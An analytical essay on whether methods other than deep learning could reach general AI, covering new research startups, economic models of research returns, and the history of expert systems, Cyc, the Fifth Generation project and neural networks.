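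Suppose Flapping Airplanes went further and set the weights of a many-layered network by a rule other than gradient descent. Its system would then count as another method, because its central learning process would be different. On Alexander's tree, it would branch off somewhere between 1967 and 2010. It could still use the layers, the software and quite possibly the chips developed for deep learning, so much of Alexander's argument about inherited resources would hold even though his guess about the learning rule would be wrong.

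The Decoder's articles on Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation describe aims and funding but no experimental results. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Cahn says the venture capital firm Sequoia invested because of the quality of the team and the importance of the problem. These are sensible reasons to fund research, but they are hardly evidence that a replacement for gradient descent is near.

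### Whether deep learning is about to stall

FutureSearch, which forecasts AI progress, argues that investors in SSI, Ineffable and AMI are betting on a plateau in language models. It estimates that SSI will first have a model among the best in the world in April 2031, Ineffable in October 2036 and AMI in June 2039, all with very wide ranges. It expects OpenAI or Anthropic to have built superintelligence by then. FutureSearch admits that the comparison is a little unfair to AMI, because a world model could succeed without appearing on any list of the best text models. But the investors still need language models to fall short, and such predictions have a poor record.

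In interviews in 2019 and early 2020, 25 experts in AI, neuroscience, psychology, philosophy and mathematics named 40 limitations of deep learning. They disagreed about how well networks generalise, and whether they form abstract concepts or can build models of cause and effect. They also disagreed about whether planning would emerge in a rich enough training environment, and whether a system has to intervene in the real world to learn. One expert expected deep learning to go nowhere, because it was good mainly at well-defined tasks with plenty of labelled data. Another thought that steady improvements, such as training networks on public code, would lead to superintelligence.

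The optimist's example has held up better, since language models that learned mostly from unlabelled text and code now carry out long programming tasks with little supervision. But the interviews can't show how common either view was, because the sample was small and deliberately varied.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a report it published in 2025, and 76% of those who answered thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was only about scaling current approaches, so the result is not a vote against deep learning, though it is often taken as one. LeCun and Sutskever could both agree with the majority while building deep networks.

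Results since then give little reason to expect an imminent stall. GPT-6 Astra scores 95% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in November 2026. OpenAI's models have also begun to improve quickly again at predicting text. Even Transformer's article on the sceptics found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon.

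Cahn writes that there is only one internet and that AI companies have run out of it. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* traces much of the improvement in pretraining between 2019 and 2024 to better data, though it warns against concluding that work on the models themselves mattered little. If better data mattered that much, a shortage of it could slow further progress. But reasoning models have improved by training on tasks with checkable answers, which doesn't require more internet text.

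Learning on the job is a weakness that is harder to fix. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. The Transformer article's writer passed a driving test after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles and still make odd mistakes. The comparison overstates the gap, because the cars didn't need all those miles to learn and a teenager has watched traffic for years before taking the wheel. But the gap is still large, and learning as fast as people do is half of the definition of AGI. Deep learning could keep improving at most tasks for years and still stop making progress on learning speed.

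### What a stall would do to the search

The most obvious effect would be on the thousands of researchers who now improve language models. Their employers would have much less reason to keep them on that work. Some would be free to try other ideas, but others would lose their jobs and might leave the field. Those who stayed would know much more about training large networks than about program search or the cortex, so they would probably start with methods close to the ones they already used. Alexander's prediction could come true for that reason even if the best method lay outside deep learning.

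If deep learning plateaued, money could move to the alternatives or disappear. Investors in the new companies are supposed to be betting on a plateau, so it ought to help them. But Nvidia, which earns its money by selling chips for deep learning, has invested in SSI, AMI, Ineffable and, by Sacra's account, Core Automation. If a stall cut demand for those chips, one of the main backers of the search for alternatives would have less to invest just as the search became more urgent. Investors with no stake in chips might also lose faith in promises about AGI.

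The chips would remain for some time after a stall. FutureSearch reports that Reflection AI, another new company, rents computing power from SpaceX for $150 million a month under a lease that either side can end on 90 days' notice. Owners with idle machines would have to accept lower rents, and a small laboratory might be able to afford experiments that only the largest companies can run today. But most of this hardware suits large networks, and chips eventually wear out, so very few would be left for a new method that took 20 years to develop.

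If progress stalled, existing AI systems could also help, since they would still be able to write code, read papers and run experiments. Core Automation already intends to use agents to automate its own research, and it could still use the best ones available at the time.

All this would make a stall look like a good moment for other methods, but it would also be bad news about the problem itself. Suppose AGI is either fairly easy, needing only a few more ideas of the ordinary kind, or hard, needing something much further from what anyone has. A stall is more likely if it is hard. Bayes' rule says how much to change one's mind:

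odds of "hard" after a stall = odds before × P(stall | hard) / P(stall | easy)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that deep learning has a 60% chance of stalling if AGI is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. A stall would then raise the probability that AGI is hard from 50% to 75%, so the researchers it freed would be working on a problem that looked harder than before.

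If deep learning stalled, how far people should revise their estimates of the difficulty of general intelligence would depend on the cause. A stall caused by a shortage of text would be little evidence about that difficulty, and it would give researchers a reason to look for a learner that needs less data. A stall that persisted despite plentiful data, compute and new training methods would be much more discouraging. Steven Byrnes could reasonably revise less than most people in either case, because he already thinks that language models lack the brain's learning algorithm and would expect them to stall whether that algorithm was easy or hard to find.

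### Whether deep learning starves its rivals

People who favour other methods often reply that the search for alternatives has hardly begun, because deep learning takes all the talent and leaves researchers little freedom. Jones, who helped invent the transformer, argues that its success has stifled the kind of research that produced it. Cahn worries that drawing people from doctoral programmes into work on scaling could delay AGI. Researchers are leaving academia. Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Mint that turnover there was the highest he had seen in a decade of teaching, and that it might become harder to train the next generation.

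Investors have been funding alternatives on a scale far beyond what academics were used to. Radical Ventures, an investment firm, counts more than 40 new AI laboratories that raised $40 billion in three years. It has probably never been easier for a researcher with a good reputation and an unusual idea to get funding.

That answers the complaint only for ideas fairly close to deep learning. Some of these companies build language models themselves, and most of the others described here train deep networks in new ways. The $180 million for Flapping Airplanes is less than half a percent of the $40 billion, and even that company might keep using gradient descent. Ermon has also raised $50 million for his own company, which applies diffusion, another deep learning technique, to text and code. Researchers working on symbolic methods and theories of the cortex have gained little of this new freedom.

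Venture capital may also be a poor way to fund a method that starts out worse than the one it is meant to replace. Cahn says he is prepared to wait five to ten years. Ashu Garg, an investor at Foundation Capital, expects the vast majority of the new laboratories to produce only slight improvements on what exists, which he thinks won't matter commercially. Neural networks would have failed that commercial test for decades. Ermon didn't count on investors staying patient, and said of starting his company, "It's now or never."

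## How much progress more researchers buy

If deep learning stalls, thousands of researchers could start looking for another approach. Economists have a standard formula for how much extra researchers speed up progress. Its estimates are discouraging for technology in general and better, though much less certain, for software. The formula may not apply at all to the search for a new paradigm.

### The research production function

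Some earlier theories of economic growth implied that doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate for good. The economist Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a modified model. Economists now usually write it as

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, such as how much an economy can produce from a given amount of labour and equipment. S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and α is a constant that sets the overall pace.

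The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because some of them repeat each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, since people tend to find the easy ones first. With β at 0 and λ at 1, the formula reduces to the older theory.

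*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the formula to technology in general, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Both values come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which assumed λ and estimated β from data.

With these values, doubling the number of researchers immediately makes progress 2^0.75 times faster, or about 1.7 times. The speed-up then fades because the larger workforce uses up the easy ideas sooner. If the number of researchers stays constant after the doubling, the formula gives

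A(t)^β = A(0)^β + αβS^λt

so A^β rises in a straight line, and the doubling makes that line 1.7 times steeper. To get back to A itself, one takes the root. In the long run, the doubled workforce reaches a level of technology only 2^(0.75/2.4) times higher by any given date, or about 1.24 times. Suppose technology starts at 1 and the original workforce begins by improving it at 1.25% a year:

| Years after the doubling | Level with original workforce | Level with doubled workforce | Advantage |
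|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.12 | 1.19 | 6% |
| 50 | 1.46 | 1.69 | 15% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 2.12 | 19% |

Within 14 years, the doubled workforce is itself back to improving technology at 1.25% a year.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, or r, is about 0.31 here. If the number of researchers rises by 4% a year, technology can improve steadily at 0.31 times that rate, or about 1.25% a year. Each time technology doubles, the field needs about nine times as many researchers to keep improving at the same rate. Jones (2022) concludes more generally that long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take a roughly 600-fold increase in research effort over that decade.

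The value of λ is hard to measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an argument by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that about half of the apparent duplication actually comes from the most able people becoming researchers first, so that later recruits are less productive on average. This effect might be small after a stall, because many of the people changing direction would already have been good enough for a leading laboratory.

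### What Moore's law required

Bloom and colleagues studied a range of industries, products and firms. For each, they divided the rate of progress by the effective number of researchers, which they typically estimated as research spending divided by wages. Nearly everywhere they looked, research effort was rising and progress per researcher was falling.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. Keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, so the average researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

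The return on chip research was better than the 18-fold increase in its workforce suggests. Over 40 years, chip density doubled about 20 times, while the workforce doubled only about 4.2 times. Each doubling of the workforce therefore went with nearly five doublings of density, an r of almost 5. The return was much lower for the whole US economy. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew by 5.15% a year and productivity by 1.41%, an r of about 0.27.

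It is less clear that the extra researchers caused the progress. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the figures for the US economy and found only weak evidence that the number of researchers affected productivity; it couldn't rule out that λ was zero. The two had risen so smoothly together that 67 years of data were only about as useful as three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. Researchers surely have some effect, but anyone who uses these numbers is relying on that prior belief about as much as on the data.

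Bloom and colleagues also had to leave out cases where they couldn't match the progress to a particular group of researchers. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and nobody knew how to count all the relevant researchers. Replacing deep learning would be much more like switching to a new kind of lamp than like packing more transistors onto a chip. The cases with good data may therefore be the least informative about a change of paradigm.

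### Returns in software and AI

For software, the most detailed evidence comes from Stockfish, a free chess program. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its efficiency, meaning how much less computing a new version needed to play as well as an old one. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on a shared platform. The best fit was λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r was about 0.83. Doubling the number of tests would make progress 1.3 times as fast at first, and would eventually make the program about 1.8 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. But running tests takes computers as well as programmers, so the number of tests only partly measures what people contribute.

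Four other fields had much less data. Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of progress for each, and they measured research effort by counting the authors of papers on the subject. The last column below is 2^r, the eventual improvement from doubling the number of researchers:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of r | 90% range | Gain from doubling researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
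| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 2.7× |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 3.0× |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 11.6× |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 2.1× |

A SAT solver works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of trucks. Neither field grew out of deep learning, so the last two rows come closest to being evidence about other methods. They suggest that symbolic software can improve a lot when more people work on it, though I wouldn't rely on the figure for SAT solvers.

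 Erdil and colleagues derived its doubling time from another paper's general remark that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

All four estimates are far above the 0.31 for technology in general, partly because they measure gains in a program's efficiency rather than in what an economy can produce. Doubling what an economy can produce is an enormous achievement, but a program that becomes twice as efficient may be able to do little more than before. Based on how transformers improve with compute, doubling their efficiency removes only about 6% of their avoidable error in predicting text.

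The estimates could also be badly wrong. The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For Stockfish this gives 2.4, nearly three times the figure from the detailed data. In computer vision, the simple method and the published estimate agree almost exactly, but no detailed record exists to check either against.

More recent work has not settled the matter. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. The estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill stress that their ranges include values both above and below 1. Whether r is above 1 matters if AI systems take over the research, because their numbers could then grow as they improved.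 If the number of human researchers is fixed and ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows whether r is above or below 1.

For language models, Ho and Whitfill started from the number of published papers on language processing, which is a poor guide to work inside companies that keep many of their methods secret. Compute also grew quickly throughout, and the formula attributes any resulting gains to researchers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most of the measured progress might come from better data.

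Without growth in compute, adding researchers could improve efficiency much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that about a decade of new algorithms raised efficiency by a factor of 3,360 at the scale of 2023 models but only about 20 on small machines. On a logarithmic scale, the second gain is 37% of the first. As a rough calculation, if the same proportion applied here, an r of 1.5 would fall to about 0.55 with compute held fixed. Doubling the number of researchers would then eventually multiply efficiency by 1.5 instead of 2.8.

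Douglas and Verstyuk use a formula in which later ideas don't get harder to find, so they have no estimate of r. They compared the formula's predictions with papers, patents, and an index built from 8,858 combinations of AI tasks and datasets. The AI winters, when funding fell and researchers were stuck on hard problems, don't stand out in their results. This may be a reason to distrust the measurements, since a field can keep publishing at a steady rate while its main approach is failing.

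### A hundredfold increase

The formula was designed for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year. A neglected method might go from 50 researchers to 5,000 soon after a stall, which is far outside that range.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an alternative to the standard formula, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. In this version, researchers first do the work that is easiest to divide, so each further increase in their numbers helps less, and the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of S. If both formulas start with the same response to a small increase, they give similar results for a doubling, which speeds up progress 1.7 times in the standard formula and 1.5 times in the alternative. But a hundredfold increase speeds it up 32 times in the standard formula and only about 4.5 times in the alternative. Data from slowly growing fields can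 hardly show which is right.

### Searching for an unknown target

Both versions describe steady improvement in something researchers can measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports, for example, that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Researchers could see whether each change helped, keep the ones that did, and build on each other's results. Someone looking for a replacement for deep learning has no comparable measure to work from, because a promising idea may score badly for years.

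Even in chess programming, where progress is easy to measure, past data gave little sign of a coming change of method. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Erdil and colleagues used a version of the formula that allows for sudden jumps, but when they fitted it only to pre-2020 data, it predicted almost none.

A search for a new paradigm may be more like a lottery in which each team holds a ticket. If N teams work independently, and each has a probability p of finding the method, the probability that at least one succeeds is

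P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

because (1 − p)^N is the probability that they all fail. Suppose each team has a 1% chance over ten years. Ten teams would then have a 10% chance between them, 20 teams an 18% chance and 100 teams a 63% chance. While success is still unlikely, doubling the number of teams nearly doubles the chance of success. That is a much better return than the 1.24 for technology in general, and it is probably the best argument for hiring more researchers.

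### Teams that share an assumption

The calculation depends on the teams being independent. Real teams read the same papers, train under the same professors and often start from the same assumption about how intelligence works, so if that assumption is wrong, all the teams that share it will fail.

Suppose the teams belong to schools, each built on one central assumption. An assumption has a 2% chance of being right. If it is right, each team in that school has a 50% chance of success, and if it is wrong, none of them can succeed. Each team still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that anyone succeeds now depends heavily on how the teams are divided:

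| Teams | Schools | Chance that at least one team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 63% |
| 100 | 20 | 32% |
| 100 | 5 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10% |

A hundred teams in five schools do about as well as ten independent teams. Adding 900 more teams to the same five schools would barely raise the chance of success, because each school's 20 teams are already enough to find the answer if the school's assumption is right. Dividing the original hundred teams among 20 schools would more than triple the chance of success.

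These invented numbers illustrate a real problem. If progress on language models stalls and the researchers who leave that work stay close to the methods they know, there could be many more teams without many more distinct approaches.

But a bigger field has room for more dissenters. If every 20 additional teams included enough dissenters to start a new school, 1,000 teams would form 50 schools and have a 64% chance of success. For funders, whether a new team is testing an unfamiliar assumption therefore matters more than the total number of teams.

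### Missing tools and steps that take time

Some parts of a search have to happen in order. Suppose a new method needs five ideas, and researchers need three years to absorb and test each one before anybody can think of the next. The search will take 15 years even with a thousand teams. More teams would probably find each idea sooner, but they couldn't shorten the three years needed to absorb and test it.

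The teams may also lack something they all need, such as a scanner that can map a human brain. Then each team's chance of success, p, is zero, and so is the chance that at least one of N teams succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^N, however large N is. Neural network researchers in 1990 were in roughly this position, since even a hundred times as many of them could not have trained GPT-4 on the computers of the time.

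Nobody can be sure in advance whether a necessary tool is missing. If there is a 40% chance that it is, the chance of success can't rise above 60%, no matter how many teams join. Needing several things lowers the limit further. Three independent requirements, each with a 50% chance of being met, would leave a limit of 12.5%. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which treats researcher-years as trials, found that requiring several achievements mainly lowers the chance of success in the early decades.

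More researchers could still help by building the missing tool. But if that tool is a much larger computer, they can't build it through research effort alone, in the strict sense of the phrase.

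## What seventy years of AI research show

From 1956, when the field got its name, until about 2012, most AI researchers worked on something other than deep learning. Their record is the closest thing to an experiment on whether research effort can produce general intelligence without deep learning. It was not a controlled experiment, because researchers chose methods partly based on what their computers could run, and those computers were extremely slow by today's standards.

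### Where the effort went

To see which ideas rose and fell, Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, tracked the words in abstracts from the AI section of a large online archive. After 2000, words tied to hand-written knowledge, such as "logic" and "rule", lost the most ground, while "data" and "network" gained. Neural networks pulled away from other learning methods only after 2012. Hao also sketches a longer history in which the leading technique changed almost every decade:

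- neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s
- symbolic approaches in the 1970s
- systems of hand-written knowledge in the 1980s
- Bayesian networks, which link probabilities together, in the 1990s
- support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes of examples, in the 2000s
- neural networks again in the 2010s

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Hao that the 2020s should bring another change. More than halfway through the decade, deep learning still leads.

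The word count is weak evidence about research effort because the archive's AI section starts in 1993 and holds only a fraction of the work done since. Many authors also file papers on vision or machine learning in other sections.

*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) compares the academic influence of symbolic AI and neural networks over time, using 65,522 publications on symbolic AI and 106,278 on neural networks from Web of Science, an index of academic publications. Neural networks led at first, symbolic AI led for roughly three decades from the early 1960s, and neural networks regained a clear lead in the mid-1990s.

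That date for the neural revival is surprising because the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* that most researchers abandoned neural networks at about the same time. Both accounts may be right. Cardon and colleagues searched for phrases such as "artificial neural network", which would also find papers by engineers who used a small network as a tool, whereas Brooks is describing AI researchers. The totals also include several years of the deep learning boom, and neither group includes statistical methods such as Bayesian networks.

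No source gives the number of researcher-years spent on AI, so any figure is a guess. In 1985 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence was planning conferences for 6,500 people. If half of them did research full-time, and the average number of researchers between 1960 and 1995 was a third of that, the total comes to nearly 40,000 researcher-years, most of them spent on work without neural networks. The true figure could easily be three times as large or a third as large.

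### Expert systems

An expert system stores what specialists know as if-then rules, and a separate program chains the rules to reach a conclusion. XCON, the best-known commercial example, worked out which parts each customer of Digital Equipment Corporation needed for a new computer. The company estimated that XCON saved it about $40 million a year. By the mid-1980s, companies around the world were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, much of it on expert systems.

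Expert systems did well within their specialities and badly just outside them. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained in 1983 that hardly any of them had the common sense of an ordinary person, and that they usually didn't recognise their own limits. His example was MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections. For a patient with cholera, it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic. This would have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died of dehydration long before then.

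Upkeep was the other problem. XCON grew to several thousand rules, and its maintainers had to change about half of them every year.

Expert systems fell short of general intelligence because of their method. Each new ability took more of the experts' time, and rules about computer parts were no use to a doctor. More money and researchers would have produced more expert systems without bringing general intelligence much closer, and faster computers would have helped only a little.

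### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason with knowledge, hold conversations and translate between languages. It spent more than ¥50 billion, roughly $400 million. The central laboratory in Tokyo opened with about 40 researchers on loan from electronics companies and later had around 100. Many more people worked for the companies that built the machines.

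The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Its planners therefore set their speed target in logical inferences per second, aiming for 100 million to a billion.

By 1992 the laboratory had machines with hundreds of processors that passed 100 million inferences a second, the lower end of the target. But they didn't converse or translate as the planners had hoped, and ordinary workstations had become so fast that few customers wanted special hardware for logic.

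The researchers got roughly the speed they had asked for, so a shortage of compute does not convincingly explain the project's shortcomings. The machines had little knowledge to reason about. People still had to write the facts and rules, and the project had no good way for a machine to learn them from data. Doubling the staff might have produced a faster machine with the same shortage of knowledge.

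### Cyc

Alarm about the Fifth Generation project helped persuade American companies to fund a joint research centre in Texas. One of its projects was Cyc, Doug Lenat's attempt to write down common sense. Cyc is the most useful of the three programmes for judging research effort, because its founders published a budget and said what would count as failure.

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to encode a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, along with the everyday knowledge its readers already have. At one short article per person per day, they expected this to take about 150 person-years over roughly a decade. Each early article needed dozens of new common-sense entries, but they predicted that after a few thousand articles this would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles, because the system would already contain most of what a new article assumed.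 They wrote that the project would need serious replanning if it was nowhere near finished after a decade.

Cyc's developers soon found that the knowledge people leave unstated mattered more than the facts in an encyclopedia. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. In the mid-1990s, Lenat still expected Cyc to begin learning on its own by reading within about ten years.

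Cyc took about 50 people four decades, according to Lenat and Marcus's *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). Those 2,000 person-years were 13 times the original estimate and produced tens of millions of hand-written statements. In 2016 its makers said it was ready for commercial work, MIT Technology Review reported in *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* puts the cost at $200 million and finds no evidence that the system has general intelligence, but notes that the company's secrecy makes this hard to judge.

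Cyc was arguably still a small effort, since the start-up Flapping Airplanes raised nearly as much in a single round. But Lenat and Marcus report that when Cyc's company tried larger teams, *total* output generally fell, because the work became less coherent and the chains of management grew longer. In the formula for research effort, that would mean a λ below zero. This is rare direct evidence about adding people to a project outside deep learning, and it counts against the view that Cyc only needed more people.

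Limited compute constrained Cyc, but it was probably not the decisive constraint. Cyc's statements are written in a logic that can express nearly anything people say, and a general theorem prover could in principle reason about all of them. But more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached the prover, and the team eventually switched it off. Cyc relies instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, such as one that solves quadratic equations. When a new application runs too slowly, the team asks experts how they avoid the long chain of reasoning and often writes another module. Cyc's builders therefore had to supply much of the reasoning by hand, as well as the knowledge.

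The physicist Stephen Wolfram admired Cyc but never managed to use it. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he calls it a "magnificent experiment" and thinks it showed the need for something beyond logic. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) is more favorable to Cyc and describes how far a system can get without everyday common sense as an open question. But it also lists tasks Lenat intended for Cyc, including translation and speech understanding, on which AI has since made great progress. Most of that progress came from learning methods that never used Cyc.

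### Two winters

Funding for AI collapsed twice. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review for the British government, which then withdrew support from most university AI research. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding deeply at about the same time, after disappointing results from projects such as speech understanding. The second collapse began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers crashed. DARPA cut its spending again, and companies gave up many of their expert systems.

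The cuts affected lines of work unequally. Neural networks had lost most of their support before the first winter, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Symbolic AI suffered in the 1970s but came back with expert systems and far more money. After 1987 it survived in specialised tools but never regained its place as the main route to general intelligence. Statistical methods gained support, partly because funders had begun to insist on measurable results and researchers in fields such as speech recognition could show falling error rates.

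The AI winters don't explain most of symbolic AI's disappointments, since funders lost patience after the disappointing results. But losing funding doesn't prove a method wrong. Neural networks were neglected for longer than symbolic AI ever was, and they later became the dominant approach.

### Neural networks

Brooks lists five separate starts for neural networks, in 1954, 1960, 1969, 1986 and 2006, with researchers repeatedly giving up in between. During those lulls, only a few people kept working on networks with many layers.

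Researchers found backpropagation, the central idea of deep learning, several times before it became famous. Control engineers used similar mathematics around 1960, and Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970 without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos proposed using it for them in the 1970s. David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at it independently in the mid-1980s, before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. The hard part was showing that the idea was useful. Since so many people found it, a shortage of researchers is unlikely to have delayed it.

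In October 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights, in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. They had trained it for less than a week on two gaming graphics cards, which had sold for about $500 each. A vision researcher later told Cardon and colleagues that he remembered error rates of 27.03%, 27.18% and 27.68% for the three best conventional entries, and 17% for AlexNet. The other teams had spent years refining similar methods and had all reached nearly the same error rate, as one would expect of teams that share an assumption.

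Someone in the room asked LeCun whether the new network differed from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. According to the same researcher, LeCun said they were exactly the same. He was exaggerating, since AlexNet used some newer training tricks, but the basic design was more than 20 years old.

AlexNet could not have won in 1990. Training it took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A good workstation of that time, at ten million operations a second, would have needed about 1,600 years, and one of the fastest supercomputers would have needed about five. This fits Hooker's view that neural networks had to wait for suitable hardware. AlexNet also needed 1.2 million labelled photographs, which researchers did not collect from the internet until the late 2000s.

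A larger research community might have produced something like AlexNet two or three years before 2012, since programmers could run general calculations on graphics cards fairly easily from 2007 and the ImageNet photographs were available by 2009. Three people were enough to make this decisive demonstration of deep learning, but they combined decades of other people's ideas with chips and photographs that had only recently become available.

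### Old methods on new machines

If neural networks looked hopeless until computers became fast enough, the same could be true of a method researchers abandoned in 1990. The historical record can't rule this out, because nobody has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a general learner that isn't a neural network. But simple arithmetic shows which methods would have gained the most from faster computers.

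A computer built for AI in 1985 performed about a million steps a second, and a leading AI chip now performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a billion times more if steps and operations are comparable. In theorem proving, as in program search, the number of possibilities multiplies with each step. With ten choices at every step, a billion times more compute lets a prover search only nine steps deeper, and Cyc often needs arguments a hundred steps long.

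Support vector machines scale better, but still not very well. In their standard form, training time grows at least with the square of the number of examples, so a thousand times more compute allows training on at most about 32 times more examples. For a neural network of fixed size, the compute needed for one pass through the data grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

In 2007 Google engineers tried an old method on a modern scale. They built a language model by counting short sequences of words in about two trillion words of text, several times more than OpenAI used for GPT-3. The counts improved machine translation, and kept improving it as the engineers added text, but they did not yield a system that could answer questions or write programs. A table of short sequences, however large, cannot use a new sentence to interpret another one.

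These examples are evidence against particular methods, but they provide little evidence about simulated evolution, which could use almost any amount of compute, or about methods nobody has invented. A hand-built system like Cyc might also benefit indirectly from today's machines if language models wrote its rules. That would greatly reduce the labour that held Cyc back, though its reasoning would still be slow. Lenat and Marcus propose combining language models with systems like Cyc.

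### Steady progress without neural networks

Non-neural research looks much more successful on well-defined problems. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records from six areas of computing and found that better algorithms had typically contributed between half as much as better hardware and just as much. Game playing is one of the six areas and covers both chess and Go:

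| Field | Rate of improvement | Part played by hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Logic (SAT) solvers | 5–15% a year in contests | little, since the contest machines barely changed |
| Chess | about 50 rating points a year for four decades | about half |
| Go | about one handicap stone a year for three decades | about half |
| Factoring large numbers | record grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades | unclear |
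| Physics simulations | varied | about half |
| Planning with whole numbers | some programs doubled in speed every year | none, since tests used the same hardware |
| Machine learning | accuracy gains shrank steeply | not estimated |

A chess player rated 50 points above an opponent can expect to score about 57%, so four decades of such gains add up to an enormous improvement. Mixed integer programming finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send. Airlines and factories depend on it. In fields like these, research has made symbolic programs far better without neural networks.

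Estimates of progress in logic solvers depend heavily on which problems are used to measure it. In a set that one expert picked to illustrate fast progress, the time for one problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996. Gains were much slower in the contests, whose organisers chose problems without knowing how much solvers would improve. Performance there improved by about 24% a year on problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, and by about 9% on those that had taken less than a second.

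This also weakens the estimate of 3.54 for the returns to research on SAT solvers, which assumed that efficiency doubled every two years. If efficiency grew by 5–15% a year, the same simple calculation gives a return of between 0.5 and 1.4. The periods differ, so the lower figures are rough too, but they make SAT solvers look much less exceptional.

Grace warns that fields with good records may be the ones that improve fastest. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) examined 113 families of algorithms and found that about half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved dramatically. Grace's findings stop in 2013, and AI Impacts cautions that machine learning has sped up since. Old trends can mislead badly, as they did in Go. Programs gained about a stone a year for three decades, then jumped from strong amateur play to AlphaGo's victory in 2016 with the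 help of deep networks.

### From hand-written chess to a small network

Chess was close to ideal for hand-written knowledge. The rules are exact, every game has a clear result, and people have written about strategy for centuries. Stockfish, which volunteers have developed since 2008, made the most of this. It searches through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. For its first 12 years it did the scoring with a formula that people had written:

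score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures one feature of the position, such as the difference in pieces, the safety of a king or the number of squares a bishop can reach, and each w sets how much that feature counts. Volunteers proposed changes, and a shared network of computers played thousands of games to test each one. By 2017 Stockfish was far stronger than any human player.

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero used a large neural network and specialized chips, so the result didn't show whether Stockfish lost because its rules for scoring positions were written by hand or because it had less computing power.

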